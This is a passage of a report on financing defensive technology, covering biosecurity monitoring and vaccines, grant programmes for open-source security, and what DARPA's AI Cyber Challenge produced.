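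Suppose (again, the figures are invented) a city would have to pay $500,000 a year to sequence its sewage, and the expected benefit is $200,000 to the city and $10 million to the places the disease would have spread to next. The city won't pay, which is a nearly pure public-goods problem. Detection has an advantage over patching because it is close to a best-shot problem. The first programme to notice an outbreak can warn everyone, so one national funder can provide most of the detection needed. But no one knows where an outbreak will begin, which is a reason to sample more than one place.

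Sequencing samples from patients is easier to fund than monitoring waste water. A doctor who learns within hours what is infecting someone in intensive care can choose a better drug, so the hospital benefits even in a year without a new disease. In November 2024 the British government announced plans to extend such a service for severe respiratory infections to as many as 30 National Health Service sites. Waste-water monitoring doesn't help treat individual patients, and its funding is less secure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national waste-water programme in 2020, mainly to track known viruses. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut it from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

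In that history, the failures come at the purchasing stage, and nothing suggests that invention is the main obstacle. Buyers have to fund a system again every year, including years when it finds nothing and looks like a waste of money. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, accordingly treats financing and governance as part of a monitoring system, alongside its infrastructure.

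### Vaccines that nobody needs yet

AI can propose an antibody or a vaccine component far faster than chemists could by trial and error. A company deciding whether to develop one still has to ask who will buy it. Let D be the cost of development, q the chance in any year of an outbreak that needs the product, and M what the company would earn if the outbreak came. Over ten years the company goes ahead only if

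[1 − (1 − q)^10] × M > D

With invented values of $300 million for D, 3 per cent for q and $1 billion for M, the chance of an outbreak within ten years is about 26 per cent. The company expects revenue of $263 million, which is less than D, so it drops the project. If the outbreak would cost the world $50 billion and the vaccine would prevent half of that, the expected benefit to everybody else is more than $6 billion.

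The Ebola vaccine followed this pattern. Canadian government scientists and their colleagues reported in 2005 that it protected monkeys. Progress was then slow for almost a decade because no one had a reason to pay for trials and doses. That changed with the West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. Merck bought the rights in late 2014, a trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked, and American regulators approved it in 2019.

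Approval is difficult for such products because there are no patients to test them on. Since 2002, the FDA has accepted animal evidence in some of these cases, when human trials would be unethical or impractical. The products also need a buyer, and no private market would have produced a smallpox antiviral. In 2011 the US government agreed to buy about $433 million worth of one from a small company, SIGA, more than 30 years after health workers had eradicated the disease. The FDA approved the drug in 2018.

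The smallpox contract came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the late, expensive stages of development. In 2024 it had around $1 billion for that work, and about $800 million more went to Project BioShield, a fund for buying products against deliberate attacks and similar threats. Internationally, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines against diseases with little commercial market. It asked donors for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and its main pledging summit raised a little over $1.5 billion.

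A single large buyer can also change its mind. In August 2025 the US health department said it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so manufacturers can target a new virus by changing the instructions. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, which many vaccine scientists disputed. Earlier that year the department had cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna, mostly for a bird-flu vaccine, including the right to buy doses.

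Whatever the merits of mRNA, the cancellations changed the calculation for the next company. If it believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will abandon its technology before an outbreak, the expected $263 million falls to $184 million. The pneumococcal vaccine commitment didn't carry quite the same risk, because pneumococcal disease kills children every year and there is always demand for a vaccine.

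Private investors have still put some money into AI biodefence. Valthos, which builds software to identify biological threats and update treatments against them, announced $30 million in October 2025 from investors including OpenAI's start-up fund. Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design countermeasures, announced $15 million the following month in a round that OpenAI led. Like the cloud company that pays for a shared library, an AI company has a particular stake in this work, since it would suffer badly if someone used its model to cause an outbreak. The combined $45 million pays for software and early laboratory work but doesn't go far towards large trials or a factory, and both start-ups will probably need governments as customers.

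Biology differs most from software in manufacturing, because every dose needs ingredients, vials and a maintained production line. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses medical countermeasures as its case study of the barriers to scaling up production. The last step, deployment, is slow in both fields. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poorer countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Faster vaccine design with AI would have barely shortened that wait.

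### Doesn't health research pay for this already?

Governments spend far more on health research than on biodefence. The US National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $47 billion in 2024. Biodefence can use technology developed for other purposes. Cancer companies improve mRNA technology, hospitals and geneticists have made sequencing cheap, and drug discovery funds most AI models of proteins. Natural pandemics also give governments a reason to prepare apart from terrorism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

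I think the objection mostly holds for invention, because a funder with $10 million for a new protein model would be adding to a very large amount of existing funding. It is much weaker for the later steps, because research grants don't pay for doses, a factory kept idle but ready, or a technician to sample the same sewer every week. The Ebola vaccine came from publicly funded research and was still delayed until an epidemic.

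The health department said its 2025 decision would not affect other uses of mRNA, so cancer research can maintain the skills and some of the equipment. But somebody would still have to pay to test a bird-flu vaccine before bird flu began to spread between people.

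## What have grant programmes paid for since 2023?

Open-source software has no public funder close to the size of the US National Institutes of Health. It depends on a handful of much smaller grant programmes run by governments, charities and technology companies. Grants are push funding, meaning the funder pays for effort in advance, whatever the result. Since 2023 these programmes have mostly paid for people's time to check and fix flaws, with few new defensive tools and very little help with installing fixes.

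### One grant, from proposal to patch

Drupal is free software for building websites, and a volunteer team handles its security. In 2026 the nonprofit Drupal Association won a six-month grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund that Google and Microsoft started in 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*.

In its proposal, the association promised to resolve at least eight security issues. It split the money among four people instead of hiring one full-time engineer. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that Drupal doesn't let engineers approve their own fixes, so a single engineer's patches would have queued for volunteer reviewers. One person scans code and writes patches, two members of the volunteer team are paid for some of their reviewing, and a fourth person looks after the servers that build and distribute updates.

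The team started in June and had resolved ten issues within six weeks. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (Farriss, 2026) reports that Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October, 106 of them in October, compared with 250 in the previous 30 months. (An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with a fixed version to install.) The grant was not responsible for all of that increase, because AI was also finding far more flaws to publish. The number of reports still waiting at the end of October would be a better test of the grant's effect.

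Finished patches don't always reach users quickly. Drupal's maintainers have to add each fix to every supported version, then test and package it before release. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*, reports that these last stages delay fixes that are already written. In November, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in Drupal's installer that Anthropic's scanner had found. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*. The grant pays for work on Drupal itself, not for updating the sites that run it.

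### The main programmes

Announcements often mix promised money with money already paid. The table separates the two and marks the amount paid as unclear where funders give no usable figure.

| Programme, funder and start | Committed | Paid | What it funds | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency, German government, 2022 | €27.4m for 2027 (draft budget, unspent) | Over €23.5m invested by late 2024 | Upkeep and security of shared open-source code | More than 60 technologies supported |
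| Alpha-Omega, AI and cloud companies, 2022 | $12.5m in March 2026, shared with its parent foundation | Unclear for this round; $4.5m to $6m in 2024 | Security engineers inside open-source projects | About 7,300 findings handled in six months (projection) |
| Secure Open Source Fund, GitHub and partners, 2024 | About $1.9m in cash, plus credits | Up to about $1.8m in cash | Three weeks of security training per project | 191 CVE entries from the first 138 projects |
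| Project Glasswing, Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $100m in credits and $4m in cash | Unclear | Searches for flaws; gifts to open-source foundations | 629 reported flaws patched by November |
| Cybersecurity grants, OpenAI, 2023 | $1m in 2023; $10m in credits in 2026 | Unclear | Research and defensive use of its models | 28 projects supported by early 2025 |
| UPGRADE, ARPA-H, 2024 | Up to $43m, depending on milestones | Unclear | Patching of hospital devices | None yet |
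| NGI Zero Commons Fund, EU, 2024 | €21.6m | Unclear | Open internet technology of all kinds | 47 new projects in October 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI, the UK's ARIA, 2024 | £59m | Unclear | AI with mathematically checked limits | Unclear |
| Ethereum funding rounds, several groups, 2019 | Varies by round | Over $150m | Mostly software for Ethereum | Organisers struggle to measure it |
| Vitalik Buterin, 2026 | About $45m in ether, over several years | Unclear | Open, verifiable software and hardware | Unclear |
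| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25bn for health and AI resilience together | Unclear | AI resilience includes biosecurity | Unclear |

### Governments

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the clearest case of a government routinely paying for open-source upkeep. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, puts the agency's budget at €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024. Shiah reports in *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure* that the agency's fund received nearly 500 proposals worth €114 million in its first two years and invested about €23 million.

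Under the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Applications Open*, an applicant's work must cost more than €50,000, the results must be free for anyone to reuse, and no other public body may have paid for the same work. The minimum keeps paperwork in proportion to the grant, but it excludes a maintainer who needs €8,000 to clear a month's backlog.

The PHP emergency has not yet brought the agency more money. *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard, 2026) reports that the government's draft budget for 2027 gives the agency €27.4 million, about €370,000 less than in 2026. The PHP Foundation's latest award from the fund was €223,680. Critics point out that the federal administration spent €481.4 million on Microsoft licences in 2025, nearly 18 times the agency's budget. The two sums aren't alternatives, because licences buy working software, but the state also runs on the open-source code. On 17 November the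 Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026) announced that the budget committee had approved €72 million more for the digital ministry than the draft proposed, and some of it may go to the agency.

The EU's money is spread more widely. NLnet (2026), the Dutch foundation that runs the NGI Zero Commons Fund with partners, announced 47 grants in October for proposals submitted by April, including one for an open-hardware wind turbine and one for a social-media publishing tool. Over the same six months, Drupal's advisories rose from about eight a month to 106, so a fund that decides this slowly can't help with a sudden surge in reports. Linux Magazine's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Gains Traction* describes a 2025 report, commissioned by GitHub, that proposed scaling up the German model for the whole EU with at least €350 million. The European Commission published an open-source strategy in June 2026, but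 no such fund exists yet.

Britain has put more money into making AI safe than into tools that protect other software. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to build a "gatekeeper" that mathematically checks whether an AI system's plan for, say, a power grid stays within agreed limits. The AI Security Institute's grants cover risks from the spread of AI and, through its Alignment Project, methods for keeping AI systems under control. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, these are mostly safety technologies rather than defensive ones.

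In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down $1.5 million from the US National Science Foundation because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes, even with other money. The money would have paid for a system to check every package uploaded to Python's public library for malicious code, instead of waiting for complaints. Three months later Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount over two years, partly for the same system. The US government's newer effort, Gold Eagle, began in July 2026 as a clearing house for reported flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the White House said Gold Eagle would use "existing authorities and resources". Those resources include CISA, which has lost more than a quarter of its staff.

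### Philanthropy

Private donors give much more to biosecurity and AI safety research than to software repair. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is one of the largest private funders of biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded about $34 million in 2025, most of it for AI safety. The Foresight Institute's grants fit the d/acc programme more closely. They total a few million dollars a year for security, AI safety and related research, and each is usually between $10,000 and $100,000, which would pay for a prototype but not for years of maintenance.

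In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether of his own, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable technology ranging from secure chips to biotechnology. He planned to spend it over several years, so the dollar amount will depend on the price of ether.

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is larger than everything else in the table combined, but it is also the vaguest, because it covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience and has no deadline. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its work. If a tenth of that went to resilience, it would be several times what most programmes in the table have paid out.

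### The companies whose models find the flaws

AI companies now help to pay for the extra work their models create. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a combined $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega and its parent, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. An equal split would be about $1.8 million per company, less than Anthropic pays two average employees in a year. The total is still large for Alpha-Omega, whose 2024 grants came to nearly $4.5 million according to the *Alpha Omega 2024 Annual Report*, or nearly $6 million according to OpenSSF.

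Drupal's grant is part of a scheme that places security engineers inside open-source projects. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* (security engineers in residence) reports 26 engineers in 11 communities, including Linux, Rust and PHP. The scheme began in May 2026, and Alpha-Omega has since renewed it for another six months.

GitHub's fund gives smaller sums to more projects. Each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two later check-ins. The first three rounds took in 138 projects, and 50 more joined in 2026, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*. The final $2,000 payments to those 50 projects, totalling $100,000, are due in spring 2027.

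OpenAI mostly gives services rather than money. Calif's audit of PHP, part of Patch the Planet, was probably worth more to PHP than a small cash grant, but someone else paid the people who then had to write the fix.

### Letting donors choose, and paying afterwards

Programmers around Ethereum have tried different ways of deciding who gets the money. Gitcoin's rounds use quadratic funding, in which many people give small amounts to projects they like and a sponsor's pool adds more. If the donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total is

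F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project receives nothing from the pool if one donor gives it $100, but it receives $9,900 if 100 donors give it $1 each, for a total of $10,000. The pool is rarely large enough to cover the full amounts, so the organisers scale the payments down.

The formula is meant to overcome free riding. Write S for the sum of the square roots and bᵢ′ for what one more dollar of funding is worth to donor i. An extra dollar from that donor raises F by S/√cᵢ dollars, so the donor keeps giving until

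bᵢ′ × S/√cᵢ = 1

which means √cᵢ = S × bᵢ′. Adding this up over all donors gives S = S × (b₁′ + b₂′ + …), so the benefits in the bracket must add up to exactly 1. Funding therefore stops where another dollar is worth one dollar to all the users together, which is the best point for the group. Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published the result in 2018.

The formula depends on donors knowing what a project is worth to them, which is a poor assumption for security. The 2,000 organisations that rely on a compression library may never have heard of it. The formula also rewards anyone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts, so organisers have to check identities.

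Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has tried retroactive funding, which pays for work that has already proved useful. This moves the risk from the funder to the builder. If a defensive tool costs $100,000 to build and has a one-in-four chance of working (invented figures), a grant-maker who backs four such tools spends $400,000 and expects one success. A retroactive funder who pays $400,000 for each success spends the same on average, but each builder has to find $100,000 first, and on average three in four never get it back. Companies with investors might accept that risk, but a volunteer maintainer could not.

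Judging past work has also proved difficult. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reviews four Optimism rounds. In the first, 24 judges struggled to tell a large benefit from a small one. By the third, judges had too much to read. The fourth relied on metrics, which saved effort but favoured projects that suited them. Taking the median of the judges' votes limited the influence of those with a conflict of interest, but it also meant that the top 1 per cent of projects received only six times as much as the median project, which would have weakened the incentive to build something vital rather than adequate.

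A funder who pays for defensive work retroactively can count how many users have installed a fix and pay accordingly, whereas a grant-maker has to guess how many will. The Ethereum rounds do not seem to have tried this.

### Finding, fixing and installing

Sorted by the step they support, the programmes are very uneven:

| Step | Main support | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Anthropic's and OpenAI's credits | Up to $110m, nearly all in kind |
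| Checking and fixing | Sovereign Tech Agency, Alpha-Omega, GitHub's fund | Roughly $45m committed in 2026 |
| Releasing fixes | Parts of Alpha-Omega's grants | No separate figure |
| Installing fixes | UPGRADE, for hospitals | Up to $43m over several years |

The boundaries are rough, because a company can also use credits to write patches, and some of the German money pays for upkeep that has little to do with security.

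Grants used to put more emphasis on finding bugs. In 2023 Alpha-Omega paid OpenRefactory, a company with an automated code-repair tool, to look for bugs in the 10,000 most important open-source libraries in three languages. *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* (Hafiz and Ahamed, 2023) reports that in four months the company's staff went through 1,079 projects by hand and sent 168 reports, many with a fix attached. Maintainers had accepted about 45 per cent of the reports and disputed about 5 per cent. Hafiz runs the company, but the figures are modest enough to be believable. This is one of the few grants that paid for the use of a narrow defensive tool.

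The newer engineers spend much of their time on existing reports. Alpha-Omega projects that they will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 a week each. That total includes both rejected reports and finished patches, so it doesn't measure the number of flaws removed.

Some grants have paid for safer software releases. According to Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025), its grantee the Rust Foundation introduced Trusted Publishing in 2025, which lets a project publish new versions without keeping a permanent password that a thief could steal. This protects users from fake updates but does not help those who don't update.

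The largest sum for keeping users' copies of software safe comes from companies. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell in May 2026, backed by $5 billion. An engineer there told Poireault that it serves Red Hat's business customers, who run at-risk package versions, which leaves out small businesses such as a bakery with an abandoned PHP site.

### The total beside one lab's payroll

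Funding for software defence in 2026 totals roughly $63 million, assuming funders spend everything they promised for the year. This consists of about $32 million for the German agency (at $1.15 to the euro), Alpha-Omega's $12.5 million, Anthropic's $4 million in gifts, $0.5 million from GitHub and a third of UPGRADE's maximum. It excludes credits, biology and AI safety research.

One developer's staff costs are a deliberately narrow measure of spending on general models. Anthropic's were $1.7 billion for one quarter, or $6.8 billion a year at that rate, so the grants would cover its payroll for about three and a half days. Including computing costs would make the gap much wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024.

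The ratio doesn't prove that $63 million is too little, because customers pay for general models and companies spend far more on their own security than any grant programme does. The German fund couldn't provide four of every five euros requested, which is better evidence of a shortage, although some of the unfunded proposals were presumably weak.

### Short terms, small sums and credits

Funders have published plenty of activity figures but almost no tests of whether software became safer. The German Sovereign Tech Fund's *SovereignTechFund Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* mainly examined whether a new team could find suitable projects and commission work from them, and what outsiders thought of it. GitHub reports in *Securing the supply chain at scale* that its first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 problems flagged by its code checker. But these maintainers had volunteered for a security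 course, so they might have fixed some of the problems anyway. The Sovereign Tech Fund could run a better test with its own records by comparing projects it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. If the accepted projects now patch serious flaws faster, the money probably helped.

Recipients complain most about short terms. Six months is a long time in an emergency but barely enough to learn a program as complicated as PHP's engine, and people with other offers won't wait to hear about a renewal. Farriss wants lasting funding that the community controls. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, another Alpha-Omega grantee, also asks for sustained funding after its monthly CVE entries rose from one in January 2026 to 80 in August. Germany has started paying some maintainers directly. One of the six people in its 2025 pilot was hugovk, a Python developer who proposed 901 code changes and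 closed 446 issues (*I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*). Several maintainers on GitHub's course said that more than three weeks would have been too much, but they were fitting the course around other work, so their comments don't support making funded jobs short.

GitHub's payments are also small. It estimates that $10,000 works out at about $500 an hour, or 20 hours of work. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* records that curl took part in the round that began in September 2025. A year later, Stenberg called curl's maintainers overloaded. The course may well have improved curl's security, but 20 hours of paid work was not enough to handle ten reports a day.

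The largest sums come as credits for the funder's own products. In 2026 each project on GitHub's course could get $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service and $10,000 in cash, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. For 50 projects, that adds up to the $5.5 million that GitHub had announced. Anthropic promised 25 times as much in credits as in gifts.

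Credits help with some jobs. Drupal's team used AI tools from Anthropic to find several flaws in Drupal, and a project that tests each fix on dozens of systems can use the computing time. But credits can't cover a reviewer's living expenses. They also cost the supplier less than their face value and introduce maintainers to its products. Funders could find out how much maintainers value credits by letting them swap credits for a smaller amount of cash. If most would take $20,000 in cash over $100,000 in credits, the cash would help them more and might cost the funder no more.

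## Do prizes produce defensive tools that people use?

A prize is pull funding, meaning the funder pays only for a result. Optimism's retroactive payments also reward results, but with a prize the funder announces the goal in advance. Anyone can enter, so the funder doesn't have to guess which applicants are good. A public test also helps buyers who can't tell good security tools from bad.

### Who enters, and who pays for the losers

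Suppose n teams enter a contest for a prize V. Each spends c, has a chance q of meeting the goal, and is as likely as any other successful team to win. Entering is worthwhile as long as

[1 − (1 − q)^n] × V / n > c

If the prize is $4 million, an entry costs $450,000 and each team has a 30 per cent chance of success (all invented figures), only eight teams will enter. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 per cent, but together they spend $3.6 million, much of it on duplicate work. The funder could get the same odds by giving all eight a grant, but it would have to choose the teams and would lose the money if they all failed.

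As with retroactive funding, teams competing for a prize have to find their own money first. Google's Lunar X Prize, for landing a robot on the moon, ended in 2018 without a winner after teams struggled to pay for a launch. The goal also has to be something judges can measure, which is easier for "patches this flaw" than for "makes hospitals safer".

The best historical evidence comes from farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, 2012) studies a century of contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran from 1839. Prizes attracted many more entrants and seem to have raised the quality of patents in the same technologies. Medals mattered more than cash, presumably because they helped sell machines.

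*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Fiona Murray, Scott Stern and colleagues, 2012) follows a $10 million contest for highly efficient cars. Writing the rules and running the contest was much harder than economic theory assumes. The organisers wanted cars that people would buy and asked entrants for plans to build 10,000 a year, but none of the winners reached that scale.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Software defence has had a larger test of prizes, the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Entrants had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds software flaws and writes patches without human help. The prizes totalled more than $29 million (DARPA, 2025).

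Most of that money arrived before the final, which helped teams that needed funds up front. Seven small businesses received $1 million each near the start. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and each finalist got $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second. Only $8.5 million depended on the final, with $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third.

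*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that AI models could not just recall the answers. In some challenges a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change to it. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models. After three unscored practice rounds, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed.

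A system scored up to 2 points for proving a flaw, usually with an input that made the program crash, and up to 6 for a patch. It could earn another point for judging whether a supplied bug report was true. The points available fell steadily to half by the deadline, 6 or 12 hours after a challenge began. A team that correctly linked a proof to its patch got a bonus of half their combined score, but a wrong link turned the bonus into a deduction.

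If a system submitted a proof and a patch three hours into a 12-hour challenge, each would earn 87.5 per cent of its full value, or 1.75 and 5.25 points. Linking them would add 3.5, for a total of 10.5. The organisers then multiplied the team's score for that challenge by

1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right nine times in ten lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent, which would reduce the 10.5 points to 9.8.

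Theori, an American and Korean security company, lost 16.3 points and second place to these penalties, a difference of $1.5 million in prize money. The penalties were still light by a maintainer's standards, since Theori came third with only 32 per cent of its patches correct. A volunteer who received two wrong patches for every right one would probably stop reading them.

The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that every team had found, so a superficial patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

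### How the winning system works

The winner was Atlantis, built by Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. When a challenge arrives, a manager program compiles the code and divides the computing and model budgets among several modules (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*).

Some modules run fuzzers, which feed a program millions of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Atlantis runs several fuzzers at once because each suits different programs, and the fuzzers share promising inputs. Fuzzers work poorly on programs that accept only precisely structured inputs, such as a PDF with a form, so language models read the code, work out the format and write scripts that generate suitable inputs. Other AI agents look for suspicious code and try to construct an input that triggers a flaw there.

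When an input causes a crash, the manager runs it again and compares the crash with earlier ones to discard duplicates. If the challenge concerns a recent change, it also checks that the input doesn't crash the old version. The patching module then runs several agents of different designs on the flaw. Each agent drafts a patch, rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. If the patch fails, the agent uses the error to try again, and the search ends when any agent's patch passes.

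The contest's incomplete logs record 1,003 proofs from Atlantis, of which 118 passed verification, and 47 patches, of which 41 passed. Atlantis spent $103,300 on computing and models, far more than any other finalist.

### What the results add up to

Published success rates for the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge differ because DARPA first said that it had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected figures, while *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by programme manager Andrew Carney, gives the older ones.

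| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

No single system did as well as these combined totals suggest. Trail of Bits, for example, found 28 flaws and patched 19. Better language models probably explain part of the improvement since the semifinal, but the organisers also changed the rules and the programs, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

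DARPA also advertised an average cost of $152 per task. According to Carney's slides, this is the average cost of any success, including a crash, a verdict on a bug report or a link between two submissions, so it isn't the cost of a fix. The slides list $359,000 in total spending on computing and models, excluding salaries. At $152 each, that is about 2,360 successes, which seven teams could not have scored on 63 planted flaws unless the count included duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before its system crashed.

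Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 per flaw. That is a more realistic price for a fix, though it still excludes the cost of the year its engineers spent building the system.

The systems found real flaws too. DARPA announced 18 and said the systems had patched 11 of them, all 11 in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 had been patched. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives 27. The fund coordinated the reports to maintainers and had engineers reproduce every bug first.

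Some of the 27 did not count as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect errors when it processes a document, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. A contest can still pay for a crash that maintainers don't consider a security flaw.

The test was also easier than the totals imply. Zhang and colleagues tried standard tools on the same 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzers found 34, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, patched 33 when given the crashing input. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

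Reliability was the teams' biggest problem. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found nearly as many planted flaws as the winner but came sixth because a bug in its software kept it from submitting many of its patches. Even so, the finalists together found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed, mostly by using language models.

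### Free code that was hard to run

Anyone who accepted prize money had to release their system as open source, according to the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). All seven finalists did. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still described the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams".

The released version of Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down. Every team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, so nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patch writer.

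The verdict seems a little harsh on the teams that released versions for ordinary computers. Trail of Bits released one that ran on a typical laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Chin and colleagues were also promoting a remedy, a shared framework called OSS-CRS. Once it existed, moving Atlantis's main bug-finding modules onto it took about eight days of one person's work. On a single machine, with $50 of model credits for each program, the modules found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Maintainers had fixed three of them when the paper appeared.

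The contest paid millions for the best system but nothing for those eight days. Requiring that a stranger be able to install the system on one computer would have cost little, although the teams might have objected to giving up some performance.

OpenSSF set up a special interest group where the former competitors could share what they learned. It took over OSS-CRS in 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). One lesson was that some maintainers thought it too aggressive for a stranger to begin by submitting an AI-written patch, so the group suggested reporting the flaw first and attaching a patch for them to consider.

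### Who uses the systems in 2026?

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite. They had earned $830,000, leaving about 40 per cent of the money unspent.

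The teams have kept finding vulnerabilities. By Woeste's count, the group behind FuzzingBrain has found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them (58 per cent). That fix rate is close to the rate for the 99 flaws that Microsoft's researchers checked by hand, and far above the 12 per cent for Anthropic's reports. Team Atlanta's system has found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP, and nine have been fixed. 42-b3yond-6ug has reported 12 in the Linux kernel and related code and ten elsewhere.

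In nearly all these cases, the people who built the system also run it. There seems to be no public count of maintainers who run one on their own code. Theori sells its system to businesses as a service called Xint, which gives it a reason to keep improving it. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software, but also looks for flaws in medical devices with the US health department. It had to build a new system for that work because device makers often supply only compiled code.

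Critical infrastructure operators, the intended beneficiaries, have shown less interest. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't see how the tool would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission to try it. The same obstacles delay a hospital's purchase of a detector, and a lower price doesn't remove them.

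The former finalists argue that their systems cost much less to run than general models such as Claude Mythos Preview. They have a commercial interest in that claim, and most of their systems depend on general models.

### The contest of 2016

DARPA had earlier run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in August 2016 with seven systems attacking each other's programs and repairing their own. The organisers wrote those programs for DECREE, a simplified operating system made for the contest, so the systems could not protect a real server without substantial changes. The rules did not require teams to publish their code.

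The winner, ForAllSecure, received $2 million for a system called Mayhem. The company turned it into a commercial testing product, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $45 million in 2020 and sold the business to the security company Bugcrowd in 2025. Shellphish, which came third, published its system, and researchers still use the program-analysis toolkit it was built on. Shellphish also reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge nine years after the contest.

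The 2016 contest left behind a company, a research tool and experienced people, but not a system that ordinary maintainers use. The newer contest used real projects, required open release, and led to accepted fixes within months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older contest, because no language model could read and write code well in 2016.

### Invention, adoption or both?

The AI Cyber Challenge's main contribution was to invention. It attracted 42 teams, showed that a system could find an unknown flaw and produce a tested patch without human help, and made the results public. Some of this would have happened anyway as general models improved, but the contest put unusual pressure on teams to make the whole process work.

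The competition also helped adoption somewhat, through the $830,000 and the teams' later work with maintainers. But that work depends on the experts who built the systems, so it can grow only as fast as they can check and report what they find.

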